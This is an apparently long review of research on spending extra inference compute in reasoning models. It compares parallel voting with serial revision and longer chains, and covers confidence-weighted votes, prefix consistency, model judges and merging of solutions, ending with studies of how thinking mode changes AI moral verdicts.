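Voting and longer reasoning both use more compute than one short answer, so a fair comparison gives them the same compute budget. Researchers have made this comparison several times since early 2025 and reached opposite conclusions.

### Four studies with different winners

*Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) compared up to 10 independent chains with up to 40 rounds of revision on 90 AIME problems. It tested QwQ, an early open reasoning model, and R1-Distill-32B, which learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output. For the same number of generated tokens, independent chains raised coverage much more than revision did in both models. Voting also kept improving accuracy for longer than revision did. Going from two chains to 16 raised R1-Distill-32B's accuracy from 59.8% to 72.9% and QwQ's from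 41.8% to 51.3%. Revision helped R1-Distill-32B only up to about 10,000 tokens, and it steadily lowered QwQ's accuracy.

Aggarwal and Welleck (2025) got the opposite result in *L1*, where they trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to reason for a requested number of tokens. At the same total number of tokens, voting over several chains was almost always less accurate than using one longer chain.

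Ma, He and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Can Be Effective Without Thinking*, made R1-Distill-32B skip its long reasoning and answer the same question many times. Choosing among these short answers often matched or beat the accuracy of one full chain, with a much shorter wait.

*The Sequential Edge* (Sharma and Chopra, 2025) reports the most one-sided result. It compares 3, 6 or 9 parallel chains with the same number of revision steps, using five open models and three tests. Revision scored higher in 43 of the 45 settings, tied in one and scored lower in one. The largest gap was on the 2025 AIME, where Qwen3-235B scored 76.7% with six revision steps and 30.0% with six parallel chains.

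| Study | Models | Tasks | Serial method | Budget | Better method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | QwQ, R1-Distill-32B | AIME 2022–24 | Up to 40 prompted revisions | Generated tokens | Parallel |
| Aggarwal and Welleck | One 1.5B model with adjustable length | Mathematics | One trained chain | Generated tokens | Serial, almost always |
| Ma and colleagues | R1-Distill-32B | Seven sets of mathematics, proofs and code | One trained chain | Tokens or waiting time | Often parallel |
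| Sharma and Chopra | Five open models | AIME 2024 and 2025, GPQA Diamond | 3 to 9 prompted revisions, then a vote | Token limit | Serial in 43 of 45 settings |

### Whether each chain has room to finish

Sharma and Chopra limited each parallel chain to 4,096 tokens. Each step of the serial method had the same limit, and before each later step the model received its earlier reasoning and a request to continue and look for errors. Six parallel chains and six serial steps therefore had the same total limit of 24,576 tokens. The serial method ended with a vote over the answers from all its steps, so it was partly a voting method too.

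The gap of 76.7% to 30.0% is 23 problems against 9 out of 30, too large to be chance. But the 4,096-token limit could explain much of it. A parallel chain that reaches the limit before solving the problem cannot continue, while a serial run can pick up the unfinished work in the next step. Zeng and colleagues tested different limits on AIME problems and found that those below about 16,000 tokens clearly lowered accuracy. Six serial steps have room for a chain of that length, but a single parallel chain does not. As in the graph tasks, voting helps little when chains stop too early.

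Other results fit this explanation. In Sharma and Chopra's experiment, gpt-oss-120b scored 56.7% on the 2025 AIME with a vote over nine chains and 63.3% with nine serial steps. Both scores are far below the 92.5% that OpenAI reports for a single chain at the highest effort setting, so the model could probably do much better with more tokens. With six chains or steps, the serial method led by an average of 22 points on the two AIME sets but only 4 points on GPQA Diamond, whose multiple-choice science questions probably need less written reasoning.

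The small size of the AIME sets matters more for the narrower wins. One problem is worth 3.3 points, and the two methods were within two problems of each other in 9 of the 30 AIME settings. The 45 settings reuse the same models and questions, so they are not 45 independent tests. Some of the paper's figures also conflict. For gpt-oss-20b on the 2025 AIME with six steps, the figure is 60.0% in the main results but at most 50.0% in a comparison of seven ways to combine the steps.

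Sharma and Chopra's experiment is harder to explain away. They gave Qwen3-30B between 2,000 and 16,000 tokens for each GPQA question and made it use the whole budget. The serial method led by 6.6 to 8.9 points at every budget. However, splitting 2,000 tokens among several chains leaves each with only a few hundred, so this experiment also favours the serial method.

A token limit can also handicap the long chain. Ma and colleagues made R1-Distill-32B skip its reasoning and go straight to a written solution by filling in the reasoning section with a statement that it had finished thinking. With about 700 tokens per answer on AMC 2023, a set of competition problems, the model scored 51.3% this way and 28.9% with normal reasoning. Many of the normal chains had presumably not reached a solution when the software cut them off and forced an answer.

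With a limit of around 3,500 tokens, normal reasoning gave a better single answer than direct solutions on most of the tests. With no limit, it was better on every test except two sets of formal proofs, where the two were about equal. However, the direct solutions used 2 to 5 times fewer tokens.

Gu, De and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Performance Gap Between Parallel and Sequential Sampling in Large Reasoning Models*, gave every chain room to finish. Their open models could use up to 32,000 tokens per answer, and Gemini 2.5 Flash had no set limit on its reasoning. They compared independent solutions with a serial method that asked the model to answer again after each solution, for up to eight solutions in a row. On the 2025 AIME, voting over independent solutions did better than the serial method for Qwen3-14B, Gemini 2.5 Flash and a 14-billion-parameter R1 model. Independent solutions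 also did better on a set of 167 programming problems, where the researchers picked the program that passed the most tests.

These models differ from Sharma and Chopra's, so the limit may not be the only reason for the opposite result. Rerunning Sharma and Chopra's comparison with a limit of 32,000 tokens per chain would show how much of their gap the limit explains.

### A trained long chain and a prompted revision

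Researchers use "sequential" or "serial" both for a long chain of reasoning that a model learned to produce during training and for revising a finished answer when prompted. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) classifies repeated refinement as sequential scaling and uses a separate category, internal scaling, for changes in how much computation the model itself does.

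Aggarwal and Welleck tested a trained long chain. Each training question ended with an instruction to think for a certain number of tokens, chosen at random between 100 and 4,000. The model then received a reward of

reward = 1[answer correct] − 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|

The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.3 points for missing the requested length by 1,000 tokens, so it learned to plan its reasoning for the space available. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, it scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than the s1 method, which cuts chains off or adds "Wait".

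One of their examples shows how additional length can help. The model had to find the largest real part of an expression with complex numbers, which equals the square root of 104,976 + 186,624. With 512 tokens, it calculated the sum as 391,600 and answered 625.6. With 3,600 tokens, it got the correct sum, 291,600, checked its work and answered 540. More generally, words that signal checking and self-correction were about twice as common in the long outputs as in the short ones.

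A vote might also have removed that slip, since other short chains could have added the numbers correctly. Voting raised accuracy by more than 10% in some cases, but it usually achieved less than a longer chain with the same number of tokens. The comparison covers one very small model whose training stopped at a chain length of about 4,000 tokens, and the parallel results come from a single run. In that range, accuracy was still rising quickly with length. Zeng and colleagues worked mostly with chains allowed up to 32,000 tokens, where extra length helped little, so the two results may describe different parts of the same curve of accuracy against length.

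Zeng and colleagues prompted models to revise finished solutions by adding "Wait" or "Alternatively". The models changed a wrong answer to a right one in less than 10% of cases. R1-Distill-32B kept its original wrong answer 72% of the time. QwQ did so only 32% of the time, but it spoiled correct answers more often than it repaired wrong ones, so revision lowered its accuracy overall.

Gu and colleagues looked for the reason that revision falls behind and tested three explanations:

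- **The vote.** Parallel sampling ends with a vote and revision normally doesn't. The researchers therefore let the serial answers vote as well, but this did not raise accuracy in mathematics.
- **The longer input.** A model that revises has to read its earlier solutions. To test whether this was a burden, they placed up to 32,000 tokens of irrelevant computer code before each programming problem. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 62.2% without the code and 63.2% with the most code.
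- **Less exploration.** A model that can see an earlier solution may not look for a different one. Several measurements supported this explanation.

When given several earlier solutions, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned for fewer than 2,000 tokens on average, and its new programs were more alike than programs written independently. On one AIME problem, Qwen3-14B repeated the same faulty argument in its seventh and eighth solutions and answered 147 both times instead of the correct 735. Its attention patterns also showed it copying from earlier solutions, whether or not they were correct.

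Revision improved with better feedback. When the researchers showed the models which tests their programs had failed, including hidden tests, revision caught up with parallel sampling for Gemini 2.5 Flash and the 14-billion-parameter R1 model, but still trailed for the 7-billion-parameter one. Programmers can't normally see hidden tests, so this experiment indicates what revision could achieve with ideal feedback.

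Training can help too. Wu, Qu and colleagues (2026) report in *Reasoning Cache* that they trained a 4-billion-parameter model to continue from its own summaries. Its score on HMMT, a contest for high-school students, rose from 40% with 16,000 tokens to nearly 70% with 512,000. The untrained model also improved with the same procedure, but much less.

The same was true of images in *UniT* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2026), which used about 12,000 examples of step-by-step correction to train a model that reads and draws pictures. Before this training, the model's pictures quickly got worse over successive rounds of correction, and it often failed to see what was wrong with them. Afterwards, repeatedly correcting one picture gave results comparable to picking the best of several independent pictures, with 2.5 times less computation.

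Differences in training may also explain part of Sharma and Chopra's result. Their two gpt-oss models were trained in long reasoning, while the other three were general instruction-following models. With six chains or steps on the AIME sets, the serial method led by an average of 8 points for the gpt-oss models and 31 points for the others. Asking a model to continue may help general models more because it prompts them to do some of the long reasoning that a reasoning model would do anyway.

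### What counts as the same cost

Which method does better can also depend on how researchers measure the budget. Gu and colleagues compared the two methods at the same number of solutions. The models reasoned less when they could see earlier solutions, so the serial method used fewer tokens, and its disadvantage was smaller per token than per solution.

Sharma and Chopra matched the limits on output tokens but did not account for the tokens the model has to read. If every step uses its full limit and the model rereads all its earlier reasoning, it reads 61,440 tokens over six steps and writes 24,576. If input tokens cost an eighth as much as output tokens, the reading adds 31% to the cost. Six parallel chains read only the question, and they finish in about a sixth of the time if they run simultaneously.

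Ma and colleagues measured waiting time by the length of the longest chain. On the mathematics part of OlympiadBench, their short parallel answers scored 55.8% with a ninth of the wait, compared with 54.1% for one full chain. They sampled up to 16 answers per question in this test, so the parallel method could be much faster and still use more tokens. Sixteen chains, each a ninth as long as the full chain, would use 1.8 times as many.

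That result also relied on a weighted vote, in which answers counted for more when the model was more confident in them. With a plain majority vote and equal token limits, skipping the reasoning beat normal reasoning by one problem on each exam, scoring 46.7% to 43.3% on the 2024 AIME and 33.3% to 30.0% on the 2025 AIME.

The saving was clearer for formal proofs, because a proof checker could pick out a correct answer from short attempts run in parallel. These attempts were at least about as accurate as one full chain, and took a seventh of the time and a quarter of the tokens.

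Comparing methods by their number of chains can hide even larger differences in token use. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) compares a plain vote over 12 chains with a method that merges the reasoning in the same 12. The vote used 15,763 tokens per question, and the merging method used 65,071, or 4.1 times as many.

### Every call charged in dollars

The most complete accounting of cost is in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?* by Yang, Li and colleagues (2026). They tested five low-cost reasoning models on their benchmark, SELF-POT, which has 350 tasks: 60 mathematics problems, 100 programming problems, 160 tasks in simulated phone and web apps, and 30 at a computer's command line. They counted every model call toward each method's cost, including calls that select or criticise answers.

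A single answer to a mathematics or programming problem could be up to 131,072 tokens long, so the length limit should not distort the comparison. The other methods had two or four times that allowance. With twice the allowance, a model wrote two answers and the software chose between them. With four times, the model either wrote three answers and then judged them, or criticised its first answer and revised it if it found fault.

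The table gives accuracy and average cost per task for the two models that could run all four methods. The other three models did not have enough context to revise.

| Tasks and model | One answer | Two answers | Three answers and a judge | One revision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 76.7%, $0.051 | 78.3%, $0.098 | 86.7%, $0.176 | 80.0%, $0.096 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-Next | 51.7%, $0.048 | 51.7%, $0.091 | 50.0%, $0.156 | 50.0%, $0.059 |
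| Programming, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 99%, $0.013 | 99%, $0.027 | 96%, $0.077 | 98%, $0.017 |
| Programming, Qwen3-Next | 76%, $0.019 | 82%, $0.038 | 75%, $0.080 | 76%, $0.025 |
| Apps, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 48.7%, $0.020 | 51.2%, $0.020 | 50.6%, $0.026 | 34.4%, $0.030 |
| Command line, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 10%, $0.307 | 10%, $0.363 | 10%, $0.438 | 0%, $0.204 |

The two most expensive methods had the same allowance, but their actual costs differed. With DeepSeek's model on mathematics, the judging method cost 3.5 times as much as one answer, while revision cost only 1.9 times as much, partly because the model often approved its first answer and stopped.

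The column for two answers provides little evidence about voting in mathematics, because a vote between two readable answers always returns the first. If they differ, they tie, and the benchmark's rule picks the earlier one. Breaking ties at random would give the same accuracy, on average, as a single sample. The small gain for DeepSeek's model may come from a first response that had no readable answer. Zeng and colleagues likewise found no benefit from a second chain.

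In programming, a second answer was much more useful because the software could run both programs on the problem's example cases and keep the one that passed more. Across the five models, this solved 31 more problems than single answers did, and it failed none that single answers had solved. GLM-5 improved most, from 66% to 81%.

Yang and colleagues also took a majority vote over the three mathematics answers written for the judge. With voting, DeepSeek's model solved 50 of the 60 problems at $0.144 each, compared with 46 for one answer and 48 for revision. These are small differences from a single run. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, solved 57 with one answer per problem at $0.103 each, so switching models was cheaper and more accurate than voting. At DeepSeek's off-peak price, which is about half, voting would cost $0.072 per problem, making it cheaper than Opus 5.5 but still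 less accurate.

Each method lost somewhere:

- **One answer** fell behind two answers in programming for four of the five models. The exception was DeepSeek's model, which already solved 99%.
- **Three answers and a judge** lowered average accuracy in programming by 8.6 points, mainly because the judging step often returned no usable choice. Simply keeping the first available program in those cases turned the loss into a gain of 3.6 points.
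- **Revision** barely changed the mathematics and programming scores. In the app tasks, DeepSeek's model reviewed its work after every two steps and completed 55 tasks instead of 78.

In the app and command-line tasks, unlike the others, an action such as sending a message can change things permanently, so a model cannot try the task several times and keep the best attempt. With the parallel methods, the model therefore drafted several plans and carried out only one. This lowered average accuracy in the app tasks by more than 4 points, but many runs failed before carrying out any plan, so the result is weak evidence about the value of comparing plans.

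When an agent's task ends in an answer rather than a lasting action, its operator can repeat the whole run and take a vote on the answers. *Deep Reasoning in General Purpose Agents via Structured Meta-Cognition* (2026) reports a test with Qwen3-32B that compared a single run with a vote over enough runs to match the token use of the paper's own method, which splits a task among many reasoning threads. Voting changed the scores by between −0.019 and +0.024 on a scale from 0 to 1. On one test, a single run scored 0.266, a vote over ten runs scored 0.247, and the paper's method scored 0.369. Separate runs tended to stop too early or invent facts in similar ways, so the vote had few correct answers to choose from.

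### Results that hold across the studies

Voting over chains helps little until they have enough room to finish, so it makes sense to let a chain finish first and then use any remaining budget for more chains. Aggarwal and Welleck found that lengthening a chain helped more than adding chains below about 4,000 tokens, and Zeng and colleagues found that extra room still helped up to about 16,000 tokens on AIME problems. These thresholds are for particular models from 2025 and will differ for others, but Mirtaheri and colleagues suggested the same order of priorities after their graph experiments.

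Asking a model to revise a finished answer, with no new information, rarely beats fresh attempts once the length limit is high enough. Zeng and colleagues and Gu and colleagues both found this, using different models and measures of cost. The evidence against long chains that a model has been trained to write is much weaker. Only two papers, one by Aggarwal and Welleck and one by Ma and colleagues, compared such chains with several shorter ones, and which did better depended on the length limit and on whether cost was measured in tokens or waiting time. SELF-POT does not settle which is better, because it never varies the length of the first answer.

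Independent attempts are also more likely than repeated revision to produce at least one correct answer. Zeng and colleagues found this for both of their models when the number of tokens was equal. Gu and colleagues compared equal numbers of solutions on the AIME, and revision still did worse when a perfect verifier picked the best solution from each set. But on problems that a model rarely solves, Rance and colleagues point out that each additional problem solved by parallel sampling often takes exponentially more computation.

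A correct attempt is useful only if the system returns it. In SELF-POT, Qwen3-Next wrote at least one correct answer to 38 of the 60 mathematics problems, but its judge picked a correct one for only 30. GLM-5 wrote a correct program for 88 of the 100 programming problems, but submitted a correct one for only 55 when the judge chose. When the software used the example cases to choose from the same programs, 87 submissions were correct, with no additional calls to the model.

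## Combining chains by more than counting answers

On the average-speed question, 50% of the samples ended in 12.5 and 30% in the correct answer, 12. A plain vote uses only the final answers, so it returns 12.5. A careful reader of the chains might notice that some of them average the two speeds without justification. Several methods use more of each chain than its final answer.

| Method | What it uses | What it returns | Cost beyond the chains | Can a correct answer win if it is not the most common? |
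|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain vote | Final answers | The most common answer | Almost none | No |
| Confidence weighting | Final answers and a score for each chain | The answer with the most weight | From almost nothing to one more model call per chain | Yes, if correct chains score higher |
| Prefix consistency | Final answers before and after the model rewrites the end of each chain | The answer with the most weight | About a quarter more text | Yes, if correct answers recur more often |
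| Model judge | The candidate solutions | One of the candidates | At least one call with a long input | Yes, if the judge recognises it |
| Merging | The candidate solutions | A new answer | One or many calls with long inputs | Yes, and the answer may be one that no chain reached |

### Weighting votes by confidence

A weighted vote gives each chain i a weight w<sub>i</sub> and returns

â = arg max<sub>a</sub> Σ<sub>i</sub> w<sub>i</sub> · 1[a<sub>i</sub> = a]

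If correct chains on the average-speed question had twice the weight of the others, 12 would score 0.30 × 2 = 0.60 and beat 12.5, at 0.50. Weighting can also reduce the number of chains needed. When a model is right 60% of the time on a yes-or-no question, a plain vote over nine chains is right 73% of the time, but doubling the weight of correct chains raises this to 90%. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) uses the same kind of calculation to argue for weighting.

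Nobody knows in advance which chains are correct, so the weights have to be based on some sign of reliability. In that paper's method, the model rates its own chains. *Deep Think with Confidence* instead uses the probabilities that the model assigned to tokens as it wrote them, and can discard all but the most confident 10% of chains before the vote. Some systems ask a second model to rate every chain, which adds a call for each chain. *VecCISC* (2026) makes fewer of these calls by filtering out chains whose reasoning duplicates another chain's.

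A small network can also learn to recognize reliable chains. Zhang, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Chronos*, trained one on old AIME problems with known answers. It scores each chain by how the token probabilities rise and fall over the last 2,048 tokens. With 128 chains per problem from Qwen3-4B, using these scores raised accuracy on the 2025 HMMT contest from 60.6% with a plain vote to 74.4%. On the 2025 AIME, both methods scored 86.7%. Scoring added only 0.0005% to the computation, but it requires access to the token probabilities.

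Other results are much weaker. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) reports a test on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with 16 samples per question. A plain vote scored 78.6% and a confidence-weighted vote scored 79.1%. Coverage was 87.2%, so weighting closed only about a twentieth of the gap between the plain vote and coverage. Taking the most confident chain scored 77.8%, which was worse than either vote.

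### Prefix consistency

Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, test whether a chain reaches the same answer again when the model has to rewrite its ending. Their method has five steps:

1. The model writes a chain, and the software records its answer.
2. The software keeps the first 75% of the chain and deletes the rest.
3. The model continues from the cut, and the software records the new answer.
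4. If the two answers match, that answer gets one vote. If they differ, each gets an eighth of a vote.
5. After repeating this for every chain, the software returns the answer with the highest total.

If one chain on the average-speed question answers 12 and reaches 12 again after the cut, 12 gets a full vote. If another chain answers 12.5 at first and 12 on its second ending, each answer gets an eighth of a vote. An answer can therefore collect votes even if none of the original chains reached it. The researchers also tried giving answers that did not recur a half or a quarter of a vote, but an eighth helped most on the hardest problems.

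The method works because correct answers tend to recur more often than wrong ones. This was true in all 20 combinations of five open reasoning models and four mathematics and science tests. For gpt-oss-120b on FrontierScience-Olympiad, a set of science problems, correct answers recurred 66% of the time and wrong ones 22%. On the 2025 AIME, the rates were 96% and 62%.

For a yes-or-no question, the consequence is easy to calculate. Let p be the share of chains with the correct answer, and let r<sub>C</sub> and r<sub>W</sub> be the rates at which correct and wrong answers recur. When a chain's two answers differ, "yes" and "no" get the same fraction of a vote, which cancels out. Only matching pairs affect the result, so with enough chains the correct answer wins when

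p · r<sub>C</sub> > (1 − p) · r<sub>W</sub>, or equivalently p > r<sub>W</sub> / (r<sub>C</sub> + r<sub>W</sub>)

At the science-problem rates, the correct answer would need a share of only about 25%, compared with 50% in a plain vote. But those rates are averages over many problems. Correct answers recurred less often on harder problems, and on a question that misleads nearly every chain, the wrong answer may recur just as reliably. If the mistake is in the first 75% of the chain, it is already there when the model starts its new ending.

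Iwase and colleagues included the rewritten endings in their token counts. Their method came within 1% of plain voting's full gain over a single chain while using a median of 4.6 times fewer tokens. The largest reduction was 21-fold, for gpt-oss-120b on the science problems, from 2.5 million tokens per problem to roughly 120,000. The method also reached higher accuracy than plain voting's plateau. On the 2025 AIME, Ministral3-14B rose from 57.6% to 61.6%, and gpt-oss-120b rose from 90% to 93%, a difference of about one problem. Nemotron3-30B already solved 90% of the AIME problems with one chain, and in that case the method needed more tokens than plain voting.

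The same experiments show that confidence scores can be misleading. Iwase and colleagues measured how often a correct chain scored higher than a wrong one on the same problem, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Prefix consistency was the best measure in 15 of the 20 settings, usually at around 0.7. For Ministral3-14B, the measures based on token probabilities were between 0.32 and 0.42. Its wrong chains tended to get higher confidence scores than its correct ones, so weighting its votes by those scores would favour its errors.

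### Having a model choose

A model can choose among chains by reading their reasoning. *The Majority is not always right* (Zhao, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2025) describes Universal Self-Consistency, which puts all the sampled solutions into one prompt and asks the model to choose the most coherent. This means a solution that appears only once can be chosen. But a coherent solution can be wrong, and a model that wrote a mistaken step may still rate it as plausible when reading it.

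Tests of self-judging suggest that this is a serious problem. Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Recursive Self-Aggregation Unlocks Deep Thinking in Large Language Models*, had a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model check its own solutions and reject those it considered wrong. This method scored 48.2% on the 2025 AIME, compared with 68.3% for a plain vote over the same number of generated solutions. A single sample scored 43.9%, so the model's judgments helped somewhat, but much less than voting did.

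Developers can instead train a separate reward model to score solutions. Zhao and colleagues used one with 72 billion parameters to pick the best of eight solutions by Qwen3-1.7B, a model about 40 times smaller. The reward model's choices scored 56.6% on the 2024 AIME, compared with 67.9% for a plain vote. When the small model answered without long reasoning, the reward model's choices did better than the vote, scoring 26.3% compared with 18.1%. Most of those solutions were poor, so they agreed on an answer less often.

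A judge's task could be easier if it examined only the disputed steps. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) proposes combining duplicate arguments, so that repetition carries no extra weight, and then checking the points where the chains diverge. This method can select a correct chain even when it is heavily outnumbered. But if every chain makes the same mistake, the judge will not check that step, because the chains do not diverge there.

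### Writing a new answer

Merging goes further than judging because the model reading the solutions can take a correct step from one, repair an error in another and write its own answer. Zhao and colleagues gave a model the problem and eight solutions, and told it that any, all or none of them might be correct. They trained the model by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its new answer was right.

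On the 2025 AIME, merging solutions beat voting only after Qwen3-1.7B was trained to merge them. The model scored 35.7% with a single solution, 45.9% with a vote over eight, and 44.9% when it merged the eight without special training. Training raised the merging score to 50.0%, still below the 61.4% of problems on which at least one of the eight solutions was correct. The advantage over voting was largest when even the most common answer had few votes. Training only on problems where the majority was wrong gave 46.1%, and adding some where it was right raised the score to 50.0%.

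Larger models can gain a lot from merging without special training. In *HEAVYSKILL*, Wang, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave each of several models eight of its own solutions in shuffled order and asked it to evaluate the reasoning instead of following the majority. The table shows results on BeyondAIME, a set of difficult competition problems. The merged score is the average over four merged answers.

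| Model | One chain | Vote over 8 | Merged answer | At least one of 8 correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 69.9% | 67.0% | 79.5% | 86.0% |
| Claude 4.5 | 58.9% | 66.0% | 63.3% | 74.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 83.1% | 83.0% | 92.0% | 96.0% |

Merging beat voting by 12.5 points for GPT-5 and 9 for Gemini, but fell slightly behind it for Claude. Gains elsewhere were often smaller. On GPQA Diamond, GPT-5 scored 89.9% with either method. On programming problems, the paper's text reports a rise from 69.7% to 85.5% for gpt-oss-20b, but 85.5% is the share of problems for which at least one of the four merged answers was right. On average, the merged answers scored 69.2%.

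The researchers also examined how often merging produces the correct answer when only a minority of solutions reach it. They had a small reasoning model generate 16 solutions to each of 10,000 questions. Among the questions on which fewer than half of the solutions were correct, merging produced the correct answer to more than 500 and failed on about 1,400. Among those on which most solutions were correct, merging produced a wrong answer to only about 30.

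Merging can be repeated. Venkatraman and colleagues started with 16 solutions, had the model write 16 new ones, each from a random group of four, and continued for ten steps. This scored 73.2% on the 2025 AIME and 47.6% on HMMT, compared with 68.3% and 35.0% for a plain vote over the same number of generated solutions. However, the comparison did not count the four earlier solutions the model has to read for each merge. On multiple-choice questions, voting was slightly better, at 48.2% to 47.4%.

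In these runs, average accuracy rose towards the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the group, but that share stayed about the same in mathematics and fell by 6 to 8% in programming. Repeated merging thus seems to have worked mainly by spreading correct solutions through the group rather than by finding new ones.

### How laboratories use merging

The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) describes the Chinese company Meituan's "heavy thinking" mode, in which a reasoning model first writes several responses in parallel. A summary model then receives the conversation so far and the answer part of each response, without the reasoning that preceded it. It reflects on these answers and writes one reply in the same style and format, which the software can add to the conversation like any other reply.

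Leaving out the reasoning keeps the input short, but the summary model cannot use a correct step that appears only in the omitted text. Meituan also found that even advanced models that write good solutions often struggle to judge whether those solutions are correct, and it added training in judging solutions.

Moonshot, another Chinese developer, offers a similar mode for Kimi K2 Thinking. The model runs eight chains at once and then combines their outputs reflectively, according to NVIDIA's *moonshotai / kimi-k2-thinking*. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, NVIDIA's *kimi k2 thinking* lists scores of 51.0% for this mode and 44.9% for the ordinary model with tools. Without a score for a plain vote over the same eight chains, it is unclear how much of the gain comes from the way the outputs are combined.

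A single model can also learn to do all of this within one response. *Parallel Thinking for Large Language Model with Path Diversity* (2026) trains a model to open several independent lines of reasoning and then summarise them. The model first learns the format from worked school problems, then practises on harder ones with reinforcement learning.

### When most of the candidates are wrong

A model merging eight solutions might evaluate the arguments or just notice which answer appears most often. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested which it does in *Consolidating Reasoning with Test-Time Training*. They took groups in which four to seven of the eight solutions were correct and swapped the final answers, so that most solutions ended in a wrong answer but kept the same reasoning. Accuracy fell by up to 52 points for a model that merged without special training and by up to 64 points for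 one trained by reinforcement learning. Much of the models' success had apparently come from counting answers, which a plain vote does with almost no extra computation.

They also gave models eight solutions that were all wrong. Working alone with a budget of 16,000 reasoning tokens, Qwen3-4B solved 71.7% of the 2025 AIME problems, but it solved only 32.9% when it read eight wrong solutions first. Wrong solutions seem to draw the model away from answers it could have found by itself.

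Their own method, TTT-Consolidate, changes the model instead of its prompt. It briefly trains a small add-on to the model's parameters on all eight chains, then the adjusted model answers the question without seeing them. In the swap test, its accuracy fell by only 5 to 17 points. When all eight solutions were wrong, it solved 69.5% of the AIME problems, but over all ten tests it was 4.5 points behind Qwen3-4B working alone. When up to three were correct, it was 10 points ahead.

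The training brings the total computation to about 1.5 times that of a plain vote over the same eight chains. On groups in which correct solutions were a minority, the method scored 35.4% with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, while a vote over 18 chains scored 22.6% despite using more computation. The researchers chose these groups because voting does badly on them, and they tested only small models, so the results don't show how much the method would help a strong model on an ordinary mix of questions.

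### Essays and arguments

Weighted votes and prefix consistency, like plain votes, work only on answers that software can match. Venkatraman and colleagues left voting out of their programming test because two programs rarely match exactly. These methods can combine the final verdicts of essays, but not their arguments.

Methods that judge or merge chains use their whole text. Google DeepMind (2026) built Aletheia, an agent for research mathematics, around a verifier that reads a complete written solution. The verifier can accept the solution, send it to a reviser for minor fixes, or have the system start again.

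Merging essays does not necessarily improve them. Wang, Guo and colleagues tested merging on Arena-Hard, a set of open-ended requests in which a judge scores responses by preference. GLM 4.6's score fell from 88.2 to 88.1, Kimi K2 Thinking's from 83.5 to 83.1, and a small reasoning model's from 20.8 to 18.7. They suggest that combining several responses may not produce the style the judge prefers.

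Merging can also hide disagreement. If 700 of 1,000 chains conclude that the doctor may warn the patient's partner, the tally shows that 300 disagree. A merged essay could be confidently one-sided and omit the split, so an operator who wants to know how divided the chains were has to keep the count as well.

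## What extra sampling and longer reasoning do to AI moral verdicts

Researchers can check a combined solution to a mathematics problem against the known answer, but for moral questions they have to measure something else. Existing studies use four different measures.

| Measure | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Agreement | The verdicts of different models on the same question |
| Consistency | One model's verdicts when they repeat or reword the question, or when the model has to act instead of judge |
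| Match with human answers | A model's verdicts and those of survey participants, or of the people who labelled a test |
| Quality of argument | A model's reasoning and a list of points that experts think it should cover |

None of these measures shows whether a verdict is morally correct. Suppose a society that accepted slavery had trained several models on its own books and newspapers. The models might all call slavery permissible however the question was worded, agree with most of the public, and cover every point that the local experts thought important. A change in one of these measures shows that extra sampling or reasoning affected the verdicts, but not that it improved them.

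### The same scenarios with thinking off and on

The most direct comparison is Madur's *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?* (2026), which tested five models on 100 scenarios, including trolley problems, harmless taboos, pandemic triage and autonomous weapons. Each model answered each scenario three times with thinking off and three times with it on, and Madur compared the majority verdicts. Each model's parameters were the same in both modes. For Gemini, "off" meant the lowest available setting, because users cannot switch its thinking off completely.

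| Model | Average thinking tokens | Verdict changed | Stated ethical framework changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33 | 1% | 9% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84 | 6% | 11% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 532 | 1% | 10% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 912 | 8% | 19% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 2,639 | 9% | 15% |

Thinking rarely changed a verdict. It more often changed the framework the model named as the basis for its verdict, such as utilitarianism, which judges acts by their consequences, or deontology, which judges them by rules and duties. But the named framework also varied on 4 to 22 of the 100 scenarios across repeated runs of the same model in the same mode, so some of the shifts in the last column are probably noise.

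The models reasoned only briefly. Claude used 33 tokens, about two sentences, and even Qwen's 2,639 were far fewer than the roughly 16,000 that helped reasoning models on contest mathematics. Madur chose light settings on purpose. The experiment therefore compares immediate verdicts with verdicts reached after brief reasoning. It does not show what a model would conclude after testing a principle against dozens of cases.

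Across all the scenarios, the five models agreed with one another about equally often with thinking on and off. With thinking off, they were unanimous on 79 scenarios, and at least one model dissented on the other 21, which included torture to stop a bomb and editing the genes of embryos. On these disputed scenarios, an average of 5.4 of the ten possible pairs of models agreed with thinking off, and 6.7 with thinking on. A four-to-one split leaves six pairs in agreement, and a three-to-two split leaves four. With thinking on, agreement rose on ten of the disputed scenarios, fell on four and stayed the same on seven.

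This is weak evidence that thinking makes models agree more. The rise has a p-value of 0.026, but Madur made about 20 comparisons, and the result is not significant after correcting for that many. Madur also chose the 21 scenarios because the models had disagreed on them with thinking off. Scenarios chosen for high disagreement will tend to show less of it when measured again, even if thinking has no effect. Agreement fell among the 79 scenarios that had been unanimous, with one model differing from the rest on four of them when thinking was on. Over all 100 scenarios, the average number of agreeing pairs rose only from about 9.0 to 9.1.

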